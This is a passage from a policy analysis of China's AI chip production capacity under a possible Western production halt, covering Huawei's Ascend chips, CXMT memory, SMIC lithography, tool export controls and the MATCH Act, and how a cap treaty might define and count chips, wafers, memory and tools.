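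Finished chips smuggled into China provide about a third of its computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). These chips would become scarcer under a halt, because factories would no longer be making new Nvidia chips to divert.

Software problems make Chinese chips less useful than their H100e count suggests. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. A halt might change that too. Epoch AI points out that Chinese developers who can't get other chips have a strong incentive to improve Huawei's software, and that the more they use it, the faster Huawei finds its faults.

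Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2028 output using Chinese HBM at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips move data to and from memory. That is almost three times the figure for arithmetic speed. Running a large model for many users often depends more on bandwidth than on arithmetic, so the paths may understate how many people China could serve with its chips.

### Observations that would settle it

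The disagreement over the next two years is about memory, and CXMT's output should resolve it. According to SemiAnalysis, CXMT will be starting about 55,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2027. If Epoch AI is right about how many chips that output can supply, Huawei will make around a million 960-class chips with Chinese HBM in 2028. Three or four million would mean Epoch AI's model is badly wrong. Analysts could also take a few of those chips apart to see who made the memory, which would distinguish Chinese-made HBM from smuggled HBM.

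It is harder to tell whether the supply of SMIC wafers is limiting Huawei's production. Output of the 950PR would give a clue, because that chip needs no HBM. If Huawei could sell many more 950PRs and had plenty of ordinary memory, but still made only about 750,000 a year, the likely reason would be a shortage of wafers or packaging.

Satellite images could provide a rough check on the totals. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on the roofs of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia and estimated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They concluded that the three buildings already operating hold about 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Such estimates are too uncertain to distinguish a national total of 240,000 chips from one of 400,000, but they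 could reveal a total that was several times too high or too low. They also depend on Epoch AI's figures, because Cottier and Bye took the mix of chips in the buildings from its sales estimates.

The images would also lag behind production. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a bare wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips. Cottier and Bye allow another four months between sale and installation. If SMIC doubled its production of Ascend dies in January 2027, the extra chips would not appear in a working data centre until about January 2028.

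Whether China follows the low or the high path depends mostly on memory factories that don't exist yet. To start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, China would need several times CXMT's present capacity, and its memory makers would have to begin building most of the new factories by about 2028. Anyone with satellite images could count those factories before the extra chips appeared.

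## Whether tool controls could hold China's output down without its consent

China's output at the end of the decade depends on factories it has yet to build, and it cannot equip them to a modern standard without foreign tools. McGuire told Congress that tools account for 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory. People who want to deny China foreign tools therefore see no need for Beijing to agree to a cap. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), credits the controls with keeping China's output of AI chips so far below that of American companies.

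A cap imposed through tool controls would need no treaty and no inspectors in China, but it would be looser than one China agreed to. The controls slow the growth of Chinese capacity, but they don't stop SMIC from running the machines it already owns or buying tools the rules don't cover.

### Which machines China can buy

Five companies sell 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chipmaking tools: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. KLA specialises in machines that inspect and measure wafers.

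Washington began by restricting individual companies. It put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in 2018 and SMIC in 2020. In 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to anyone in China. In October 2022 it extended its own controls to the whole country, covering the tools needed to make advanced memory and processors of the 14- and 16-nanometre class or finer. The Dutch restricted exports of ASML's best DUV machines in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

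American rules are still stricter than Dutch and Japanese ones. The table follows McGuire's account of November 2025.

| What a Chinese firm might want | Can American suppliers provide it? | Can Dutch and Japanese suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| An EUV machine | They make none | No |
| A DUV machine for fine patterns | They make none | Only some models |
| Other tools for a factory that makes advanced chips | No | Yes, except certain advanced tools |
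| Repairs and support at such a factory | No | Mostly yes |
| Parts for a Chinese toolmaker | Mostly no | Mostly yes |

The United States already has a legal way to close the difference. Its foreign direct product rule lets it control a machine made abroad if the machine depends on American technology, and McGuire says practically every chipmaking tool does. But the rule exempts 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an older multilateral regime, is little help because adding controls requires consensus and Russia is a member.

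### How SMIC manages without EUV

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the factory's technique but cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, use 193-nanometre light and keep a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which allows an NA of 1.35. With k at 0.3, an immersion machine can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. At the same k, an EUV machine with 13.5-nanometre light and an NA of 0.33 can print lines about 12 nanometres wide.

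The finest wires in a 7-nanometre-class chip are about 20 nanometres wide, despite the name. An EUV machine can print them in one exposure, but an immersion machine can't. A factory without EUV can print every second line, then shift the pattern and print the lines in between. It can also print a coarse line, coat its sides with a thin film and remove the original, which leaves two thin lines. The second method moves much of the work from lithography to deposition and etching, where Chinese toolmakers are stronger.

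The errors from these additional passes add up. If each pass spoiled 1 per cent of the dies, thirty passes would spoil about a quarter of them. Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the yield of this approach at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80.

In an earlier analysis, mostly about Huawei's phones, SemiAnalysis judged that SMIC's 7-nanometre process had good yields. Both judgements could be right, because defects ruin a larger share of large dies than of small ones. If the 40 per cent refers to dies the size of the Ascend 950's, the same defect rate would leave about 73 per cent of small phone dies usable.

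David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. According to McGuire, China was two generations behind the leading chipmakers in processors in 2019 and three behind by late 2025. The controls have therefore done well at limiting how advanced China's chips are, but they have a weaker record of limiting how many it makes, which a cap would also have to do.

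### What Chinese toolmakers can supply

Lithography is the step where Chinese toolmakers are weakest. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the leading Chinese maker of lithography machines, says its dry machines have processed more than 10 million wafers at top Chinese factories and run more than 92 per cent of the time. The claim comes from a company statement that names no customers (Ma Jingjing, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*). Dry machines are useful for coarser layers, but SMIC needs immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer, for the finest ones.

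China began producing immersion machines only in 2026. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes a move towards "limited commercial deployment". *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. At five a year, Chinese suppliers would need 18 years to match the 90 immersion machines that Chinese factories bought from ASML in 2024.

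China has no EUV machine in production. According to James, it has a prototype, which had made no chips by August 2026. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, as *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports.

The same month, a start-up called Langdao Silex drew attention with a prototype light source, one of the hardest parts of such a machine to build. Like ASML's, it fires a laser at tiny droplets of metal, turning them into plasma that gives off EUV light. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports the company's claims of more than 15 watts of power, 90 per cent domestic components and over 100 hours of continuous operation. Langdao exhibited the device in Shanghai without switching it on.

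The coating on a wafer needs a certain dose of light, so a low-power source can expose only a few wafers an hour. ASML's early EUV machines had sources of up to 11 watts in 2012. Later models started at 125 to 150 watts, which Tom's Hardware says was still far from enough for high-volume production. Langdao also seems to measure its 15 watts at the plasma, before the collecting mirrors lose some of the light, whereas ASML measures after that loss.

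Langdao expects to commercialise its source in three to five years, but a factory would need a complete EUV machine. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable one within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks Beijing may publicise prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. IAPS says ASML needed 17 years and 6 billion euros to bring EUV to market at scale. China could be quicker, since it knows the method works and can recruit people who have used it, but a domestic EUV machine is unlikely to add to its AI chip output before the 2030s.

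Chinese firms do much better in etching and deposition. Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* describes Naura taking market share from American suppliers in both. AMEC's main strength is etching. SiCarrier, a state-backed firm in Shenzhen with ties to Huawei, has exhibited a wide range of equipment, but outsiders have little evidence of how well the tools work on a production line. James reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell KLA in etching and deposition, but this comparison shows little because KLA earns most of its money from inspection. McGuire credited American and allied firms with the entire market for the most advanced etching and deposition tools.

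He also put their share of the market for inspection and measuring tools at 100 per cent. These tools get less attention than lithography, but a 7-nanometre line without EUV relies on them heavily. Engineers use them to check that each exposure lines up with the last and to find defects before the factory builds more layers on top. A factory that lost its inspection tools could still make chips, but it would struggle to find out why so many failed.

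Chinese tools also contain foreign parts. Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subsystems. Toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from competing vendors, so when Washington stopped American firms from selling to most Chinese toolmakers, Japanese firms could take over many of the orders. McGuire estimated in 2025 that a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing finer than 90-nanometre chips, a class that dates from 2004. The new immersion machines should allow finer chips if they prove reliable.

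### Where the controls leak

Allied sales partly offset the American rules. A congressional investigation found that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese entities that American firms could not supply. Their total revenue from China grew by only half. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

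China may already have enough immersion lithography machines to produce the output that worries advocates of a cap. A rough calculation assumes that a 7-nanometre-class wafer goes through an immersion machine 35 times and that one machine can make 4,000 exposures a day. China would then need about 30 machines to start 100,000 such wafers a month, the level Nikkei's sources expect it to reach within one to two years. Even if it needed 90, Chinese factories bought that many in 2024. Many of the machines make older chips and memory, but Beijing could reassign some. A ban on new lithography sales would therefore do little to stop SMIC's expansion over the next few years, although a shortage of other tools might stop it.

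Restricting the servicing of tools would be more effective. American companies have stopped all support at China's advanced factories, but engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron still work on site, including at SMIC and Huawei facilities. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says yields at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance.

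Chinese companies can also get round the rules through affiliates. The Entity List covers only the parts of a company that Washington names, and Washington has shelved the rule that would have covered subsidiaries automatically. McGuire listed Huawei-affiliated factories that Washington had not named, some of them across the street from factories it had named. IAPS says that Huawei used networks of affiliates to buy immersion machines. American officials need the Chinese authorities' permission to inspect a buyer.

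The gap in tool controls that matters most for AI chips may be at CXMT, because Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory. In November 2025, McGuire urged Washington to put CXMT on the Entity List. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company reportedly recalculated its chips' features so that they fell outside the 2022 American controls. IO+ reports that CXMT and the memory maker YMTC have stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion. Lithography controls that started now would therefore affect CXMT too late to change the forecasts for 2028.

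### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would close most of these gaps. According to Tom's Hardware, American agencies would have 60 days to identify the machines and factories it covers, and the Commerce Department would have 150 days to negotiate matching controls with allies. Arthur Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, adds that the government could extend the deadline by up to 90 days. If the talks failed, Washington would apply its own rules to any foreign tool that contains American technology.

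The bill covers Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC and all their subsidiaries and affiliates, according to a summary from the office of Senator Ricketts (2026), a lead sponsor. Anyone who wanted to repair a machine at one of the covered factories would need a licence, which the government would normally refuse. The sponsors hope to attach the bill to the annual defence bill in December 2026. The Commerce Department's November rule dealt with AI chips, remote access to them and contract chipmaking (*KI-Chip-Exportregeln*, 2026), so it left tools to Congress.

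The Dutch government calls the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma Tong, 2026) reports that if it passed, the Dutch would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. A trade expert cited in *Готовим меры против США* (CNews, 2026) suggested using the EU's blocking statute, a 1996 law that protects European companies from other countries' sanctions. If the EU did so, complying with the bill could put ASML in breach of European law.

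### If Western chip factories stopped

These disputes have arisen during a boom. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025, largely because AI has raised demand elsewhere. A Western production halt would reduce that demand and raise China's share again. If ASML's sales outside China fell by half while its sales to China stayed the same, China's share would rise to a third. China would also still be building factories. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects Chinese factory construction to support demand in 2027 and beyond, according to Zhang Weilan (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*.

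ASML already lobbies against tighter controls, even though it has plenty of customers outside China. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimates that a full ban on servicing in China would cost it 14 to 15 per cent of its revenue. If a halt took away half its other business, the same loss would be nearly a quarter of its remaining revenue, and the company would probably press its government much harder. A halt that covered only AI chips would cost toolmakers less, because they could still sell equipment for making phone chips, car chips and ordinary memory. A government that wanted the controls to last could pay toolmakers for lost sales, but none of the main pause proposals includes a budget for this.

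A freeze on new Western tools would also let Chinese toolmakers catch up with their Western competitors. That would matter a lot for market share after the freeze, but less for China's chip output during it. SMIC's output depends on how many usable machines it can get, and a pause at ASML would not help SMEE build more of them. If Western toolmakers laid off engineers, though, Chinese firms might hire some of them.

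How long the halt lasts matters more. In two years, at the present rate, Chinese makers would produce about ten immersion machines, and Langdao would still be developing its light source. A halt that lasted into the late 2030s would give China the decade that Jo's experts think it needs to build an EUV machine. Tool controls would therefore be most dependable in the early years, when Huawei would add little computing power anyway, and least dependable later, when its output could overtake the Western stock.

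Enforcement would also depend on whether allies joined by choice or under pressure. The Dutch have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and IO+ reports that they prefer case-by-case licences agreed voluntarily to blanket rules set in Washington. They object mainly to compulsion. If the Netherlands and Japan had helped negotiate a halt, they would have their own reason to keep the controls in place, since every new Ascend chip would weaken an agreement they had signed. If Washington halted its own chipmaking and then ordered ASML to refuse its remaining large customer, Dutch resistance would probably be stronger than it is now.

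Beijing would also press the governments that impose tool controls to relax them. *Chip Wars Update*, a newsletter by the commentator kdwalmsley, reports that China put a German company that makes coating materials for ASML on its export control list. The newsletter also cites a Bloomberg headline about an EU plan to lift a sanction on a Chinese firm to save an ASML supplier. Washington gave way under similar pressure in July 2025, when it dropped licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. If governments trade away controls in ordinary commercial disputes, they might not keep them through several years of a halt that cost their own industries far more.

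### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

ASML's Dassen says that the MATCH Act would accelerate China's development of competing machines. ASML has an interest in saying so, but Hindustan Times also criticizes the bill, arguing that it would harm Western firms while doing little to slow China's push for self-sufficiency. It cites Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran, who expects that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, the machines would probably pass to the Chinese firm Shanghai Aishengna. That firm could then hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them.

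The argument has a plausible mechanism. Chipmaking tools improve through use, because engineers find faults on a production line that they would miss in a laboratory. Before the controls, a Chinese factory had little reason to risk its wafers on an unproven domestic machine when it could buy one from Applied Materials. Once Washington cut off the American supply, SMIC had to try Chinese machines.

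The market figures fit this account. Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from less than 10 per cent in 2021 to more than 25 per cent in 2026. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, reports that China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 per cent in early 2025 while its total chip investment dipped. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* also finds that Chinese investment has intensified, and that American firms are losing the market share that pays for their research.

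However, Feith points out that China's drive for its own chip industry is older than the controls. In 2014, Beijing set a national goal of leading the world across the chip supply chain, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted in The Cipher Brief, puts state support from 2014 to 2030 at well over $150 billion. Chinese toolmakers' market share can also rise because foreign firms have left, even if Chinese tools have not become much better. Chinese toolmakers have gained least in lithography, where the controls began.

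If controls were driving China's push to make its own chips, easing them should weaken it. Washington eased its controls on chips in January 2026, opening the way for sales of Nvidia's H200. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran 2026) found that the decision did not appear to alter China's effort to build its own AI hardware. Beijing reportedly made some purchases of foreign chips conditional on buying domestic ones as well. But Tang and Tran were writing only a month after the decision, and China has good reason to prepare for another embargo after experiencing one. Their evidence shows that easing controls doesn't quickly undo China's push, but not whether the controls strengthened it in the first place.

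Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst quoted by Ma Jingjing, calls self-reliance an "unstoppable trend" whether Washington tightens its controls or eases them. If he is right, Dassen's warning is much weaker, because tighter controls could hardly speed up something China would do at full effort anyway. People often make the two claims together, but they support different policies.

The effect also depends on whether controls cover chips or tools. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that broad restrictions on chip exports hasten China's rise, but it supports allied controls on tools, which it expects to remain a chokepoint in the near term. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have to win. A ban on tools helps Naura in the same way, but it also takes away machines that SMIC needs to make chips for Huawei's customers. Tool controls have probably both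 made China's toolmakers try harder and reduced the number of AI chips China can make this decade. That is worthwhile for a cap of two or three years, but over a longer cap the controls could leave China with a tool industry that no foreign government can cut off.

A ban on servicing would be the best test of this argument, because China has already stockpiled so many machines. If Congress passed the MATCH Act in December 2026 and Washington used the full 240 days for talks, the ban would start around August 2027. On IO+'s estimate, SMIC's yields should fall by early 2029 at the latest. If Huawei's output dropped and stayed down, McGuire would have been right about ASML's engineers. If it recovered within a year because the ban had led Chinese firms to learn to maintain the machines, Dassen and Graphein's fears would have been justified.

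Without a ban, analysts could count the Chinese immersion machines that enter service on 7-nanometre lines each year. A rise from five to several dozen before 2030 would mean that control over lithography was weakening. They could also compare tools that were controlled at different times with tools that are about as hard to develop but were never controlled. If controls speed up Chinese development, domestic suppliers should have gained faster in the controlled group. Sales figures for each type of machine could show whether they did, but Bernstein gives only a single figure for all tools.

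## Which Chinese factories and products a cap would have to cover

Tool controls are most dependable in the first few years, so a longer cap would need Beijing to sign an agreement specifying which factories and products it covers. A production halt would only require defining which chips count as AI chips. A rate limit would also need a unit for measuring production, and a technology freeze would need a list of processes and machines. Negotiators could apply these rules at four points in China's supply chain: finished chips, advanced wafers, memory and chipmaking machines. At most of these points, the same firms also make parts for phones and other ordinary goods, often on the same machines.

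Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. For existing hardware, they avoid this problem by measuring whole clusters, so that any cluster above 16 H100e must be registered, whatever its chips were designed for. A production cap can't use that method, because manufacturers have to know whether a chip counts before anyone links it to others.

### Finished chips

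The most direct limit would apply to finished chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other designers. Inspectors would rate each chip in H100e and add up the ratings. Under the MIRI draft, a chip's rating is the number of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The Ascend 950 therefore counts as 0.51 H100e whether it handles 8-bit numbers or twice as many 4-bit ones.

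Huawei might still gain from a better number format. In a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's rotating chairman claims that the company's own 8-bit format is nearly as precise as the standard 16-bit one (Xu 2025). If so, a 950 could match an H100 on work that would otherwise need 16 bits, although its rating is half the H100's.

Ratings also depend on which product inspectors look at. Huawei announced the Ascend 950PR at 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, but the Atlas 350 card built on it performs 1,560 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. The card would count as 0.39 H100e. That rating would be fair if Huawei had permanently disabled part of the chip, but if Huawei had only lowered the chip's speed, an owner might be able to raise it again after the count.

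Few civilian products overlap with AI chips at this stage, since phones, for example, don't use Ascend chips. The overlap is with weaker AI chips. Cambricon aims to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, up to 300,000 of them its Siyuan 590 and 690 models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. At least 200,000 or so would be other models, and a cap would need a minimum performance rating to determine whether they count.

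A cap on finished chips would also need to count dies, because the easiest way to comply on paper would be to leave chips unfinished. SMIC could make processor dies, CXMT could make memory, and Huawei could store both until it wanted to leave the agreement. Only packaging would remain, and that is China's strongest stage. Huawei has built up such stocks before. In 2024 it bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, according to Epoch AI, and also stockpiled foreign memory.

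Rejected dies would complicate that count. Only about 20 per cent of Cambricon's largest dies reportedly work, and a manufacturer can sell some of the rest as weaker products. The MIRI draft treats a defective AI chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. If negotiators extended that rule to dies, inspectors would have to account for about four rejects for every good die at that yield.

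### Wafers from lines that also make phone processors

A limit on advanced wafers would cap the number that SMIC starts on its 7-nanometre-class lines. Wafers are easier to count than computing power, but SMIC uses the same family of processes for phone processors as for AI chips such as Huawei's Ascends and Cambricon's.

If Huawei needed 30 million phone processors a year, SMIC could make roughly 2.3 million more Ascend 950s a year by using the wafers for those processors to make Ascends instead. That is more than twice as many 950s as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The Huawei phone processor that Epoch AI uses as an example covers 137 square millimetres, so a wafer holds about 460 of them, and about 320 work if the yield is 70 per cent. At that yield, 30 million processors would take about 7,800 wafers a month, and each wafer could instead supply about 25 Ascend 950s. SMIC would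 need new masks, the plates that carry each layer's pattern, but it would not need to start any more wafers.

A limit on all 7-nanometre-class wafers would therefore either hurt phone production or leave room for many more Ascend chips. A limit on AI wafers alone would spare phone production, but inspectors would have to tell AI wafers from phone wafers.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security faced this problem when it wrote *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an export rule meant to stop Chinese firms from ordering AI chips abroad under false descriptions. The agency found that a contract factory may struggle to work out a chip's performance from its design file, and may have no contractual right to analyse the file. It therefore chose features that factories and packaging firms can verify. These firms must presume that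 any processor made at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer is an AI chip for data centres unless they can show otherwise, for example by showing that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, that limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The agency estimates a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the transistor density of its process. By that method, the two dies of an Ascend 950 have about 90 billion transistors in total. The phone processor has about 21 billion at the density Huawei gives for its 2025 phone chips, so the test easily separates the two.

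A transistor limit will be less effective at sparing phones as Huawei adopts LogicFolding, its die-stacking method, in its phone chips. Huawei says its 2026 phone chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. If that chip has the same footprint as the earlier one, it has about 33 billion transistors, already over the lowest limit. At the density Huawei plans for 2030, a chip of that size would have 40 billion. Negotiators would have to keep raising the limit to spare phones, and each increase would also allow a larger AI chip.

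The American rule also relies on TSMC and the packaging firms to report honestly on customers who may be lying. Under a cap, SMIC, the packaging firm and Huawei could all gain by understating what a chip can do, so a Chinese factory's reports would be much less reliable.

The text would also have to define factories by what they can make, because a list of companies would soon be out of date. A limit that named only SMIC would let Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked plants take over the work. Article VI of the MIRI draft covers factories "producing or potentially producing" AI chips. Read broadly, that includes any 7-nanometre-class line in China, even one that has only made phone processors.

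### Memory and the case of the Ascend 950PR

HBM looks like the best product to cap, since Huawei is short of it and only CXMT and XMC make it in China. Inspectors could count it in stacks or gigabytes. But CXMT also makes ordinary memory for phones. TechInsights' *CXMT CXDB6CCDM-MA G3 8Gb LPDDR4X Memory Floorplan Analysis* describes one such chip, taken from a Tecno Spark 20.

A cap on CXMT's total memory wafers would restrict the supply for such phones but still let HBM output grow. Epoch AI expects HBM's share of CXMT's wafers to rise from 9 per cent in 2026 to more than 30 per cent by 2030. The forecast of 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 implies a total of about 330,000. If CXMT kept that total constant and used 30 per cent of it for HBM, it would make about 100,000 HBM wafers a month, the level SemiAnalysis forecasts for the end of 2028.

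A cap would therefore need to count HBM separately, and the American rule offers a workable test. It classes as advanced memory any die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical channels that connect the layers of a stack. Ordinary phone memory doesn't need them. The rule also covers memory that stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. The die from the Tecno phone stores about 0.18, just below that threshold. The agency first set the density threshold at 0.288, a figure from a theoretical industry roadmap, and lowered it after finding that real chips of the generation it meant to cover were less dense.

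This would deal with wafers that CXMT moves to HBM, but it would probably not catch the Ascend 950PR. Xu calls the chip's memory a "proprietary, low-cost HBM". Epoch AI thinks it is probably ordinary low-power memory, but says CXMT may have designed something in between. The market research firm TrendForce says Huawei has not disclosed where or how the memory is made. Huawei could therefore tell customers that the 950PR uses HBM and tell inspectors that it uses ordinary memory. Taking a chip apart would probably show which kind of memory it uses.

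If Epoch AI is right, a limit on HBM would not cover about 380,000 of the 880,000 H100e that Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The problem may outlast this year's shortage, since The Indian Express reports that Huawei plans to release a 960PR in the third quarter of 2027, though the newspaper doesn't describe its memory.

Extending the limit to ordinary memory wouldn't help, because a limit tight enough to stop the 950PR would have to shut down almost all of CXMT's ordinary business. The 750,000 950PR chips expected in 2026 need 96 million gigabytes of memory, about as much as 12 million phones with 8 gigabytes each. If CXMT made it all with dies like the one in the Tecno phone, and 80 per cent of them worked, it would need about 6,700 wafers a month, less than 3 per cent of its capacity.

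Inspectors would have to identify the 950PR by its processor instead. Besides HBM, the notes on the If Anyone Builds It treaty mention specialised units for multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic in AI, as a sign of an AI chip. The 950PR has these units, but so do modern phone processors, on a much smaller scale. The definition would therefore need a minimum size for the units to avoid covering phones, which the notes describe as easy to tell apart from AI chips.

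The cap would also have to cover the 950PR, because it uses the same processor die as the 950DT. If the 950PR were exempt, SMIC could make any number of dies for it, and nobody could tell by inspecting them whether Huawei planned to package some with HBM as 950DTs.

### What a cap would mean for Chinese toolmakers

A cap on machines would limit how much new equipment Chinese factories could install. Scher and colleagues define AI chip manufacturing equipment as any equipment used to make, test or package AI chips. But AMEC's etching machines and Naura's deposition machines can also help make phone processors and memory. The MIRI draft doesn't restrict sales, within or between member countries, of advanced equipment used for other chips. Naura could therefore equip a SMIC line for phone processors without the council's consent, and SMIC could later switch the line to Ascend AI chips.

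Negotiators could close that gap by covering every machine capable of advanced production, whoever buys it. McGuire wants American export controls to work that way. But if the MIRI draft were changed in the same way, Chinese toolmakers would need Washington's consent for nearly all their advanced business, including machines for factories that make phone chips. Beijing would find that very hard to accept. It would be easier for Beijing to accept an annual limit on the number of machines installed on 7-nanometre-class lines, with no veto over individual sales.

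Immersion lithography machines would be the natural machines to count, since China makes only about five a year. But counting new machines would miss upgrades to old ones. The American rule added controls on parts and software that help a DUV machine print finer features or align its exposures more accurately. A cap would need similar controls, or the toolmaker SMEE could upgrade machines already in factories instead of delivering new ones.

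Negotiators who copied the machine list from American export controls would leave out the bonding tools used for LogicFolding. Epoch AI finds that the controls don't cover most of the machines that bond one die or wafer to another. Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, earned about 27 per cent of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Naura presented its own bonding machine in March 2026.

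These machines also have civilian uses. The memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers to make storage chips, and Huawei is practising on phone processors. A technology freeze that covered only AI chips would let that practice continue. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts advances in making "AI-relevant chips". That term might be broad enough to include phone processors made for practice, but a phone maker would dispute it.

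### Nvidia-class chips and everything else

A cap could define AI chips by comparison with Nvidia's, which would exempt phones and almost everything else. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) drew a similar line for export policy in January 2026, when it eased its policy on exports to China of "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents", along with weaker chips. The H200 performs as many operations per second as the H100, so it counts as 1 H100e.

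A cap that covered only chips rated at 1 H100e or more would miss every Ascend chip that Huawei makes in 2026, since even the 910C rates only about 0.8. The Ascend 960, due in 2027, would be the first to count, at 1.01, but Huawei could bring it below the threshold by slowing it by about 1 per cent. If negotiators set the threshold at the level of Nvidia's B300, about 3.4 H100e, even the Ascend 970, due in 2028, would fall below it.

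In 2023 the American agency similarly found that some chips below the thresholds in its first AI chip controls were nearly as good for training AI models as those above, and it tightened the rules.

A high threshold would be especially unsuitable for Huawei, because the company links many weak chips to make up for the low speed of each. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD joins 8,192 950DT chips, equivalent to about 4,100 H100e. Huawei also announced a cluster of more than 500,000 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025). If those were all 950DTs, the cluster would have over 250,000 H100e, and none of it would count towards a cap on Nvidia-class chips.

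Linked chips are worth somewhat less than their total computing power suggests. In the SuperPoD, data travelling between distant chips passes through shared connections that can become congested. Epoch AI writes that Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how serious this is. But if the cap counted these chips at a discount, Huawei could make more of them because of a weakness that better software could reduce.

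A wide definition would cover the weak chips, but also many other products. The MIRI draft defines any chip made at 28 nanometres or finer as "advanced", though it uses this definition to control exports to countries outside the agreement, not to limit production. The American rule covers chips made at 16 nanometres or finer, and still affects so many industries that the agency approved 33 designers in advance. They include Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, which design phone processors; Tesla, NXP and Infineon, which supply chips for cars; and Nokia and Cisco, which make telecoms equipment.

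Approving trusted designers works reasonably well when different companies make different products. But Huawei designs phone processors, server processors for banks and Ascend AI chips, and also sells telecoms equipment. Exempting phone or telecoms companies would therefore exempt China's largest producer of AI chips.

The exemptions would have to apply to products, and a low minimum rating would provide most of them. Without one, a limit on total H100e would include phones. Suppose a phone's AI unit performs 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly what recent high-end phones offer. Each phone would then rate about 0.018 H100e, and 30 million phones would add about 530,000 H100e, almost as much as all the Ascend 950s expected in 2026. A minimum of 0.1 H100e would exclude those phones and still cover every current Ascend. It would probably also cover some self-driving car chips and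 gaming graphics cards, which Beijing might want to list as exceptions.

Designers could try to evade the cap by building chips just below the minimum, but Huawei would need more than five 0.09 H100e chips to replace one 950, each with its own package and connections. A lower minimum would make this evasion more expensive.

### Five limits on the same chip

Negotiators who wanted to let Huawei make 500,000 Ascend 950DTs a year (about 250,000 H100e) could write that allowance in five ways. The table shows what each version would let Huawei do, assuming it could get any parts that version didn't limit.

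| What the cap limits | Amount that allows 500,000 of the 950DT | How Huawei could add computing power | Possible result (H100e a year) |
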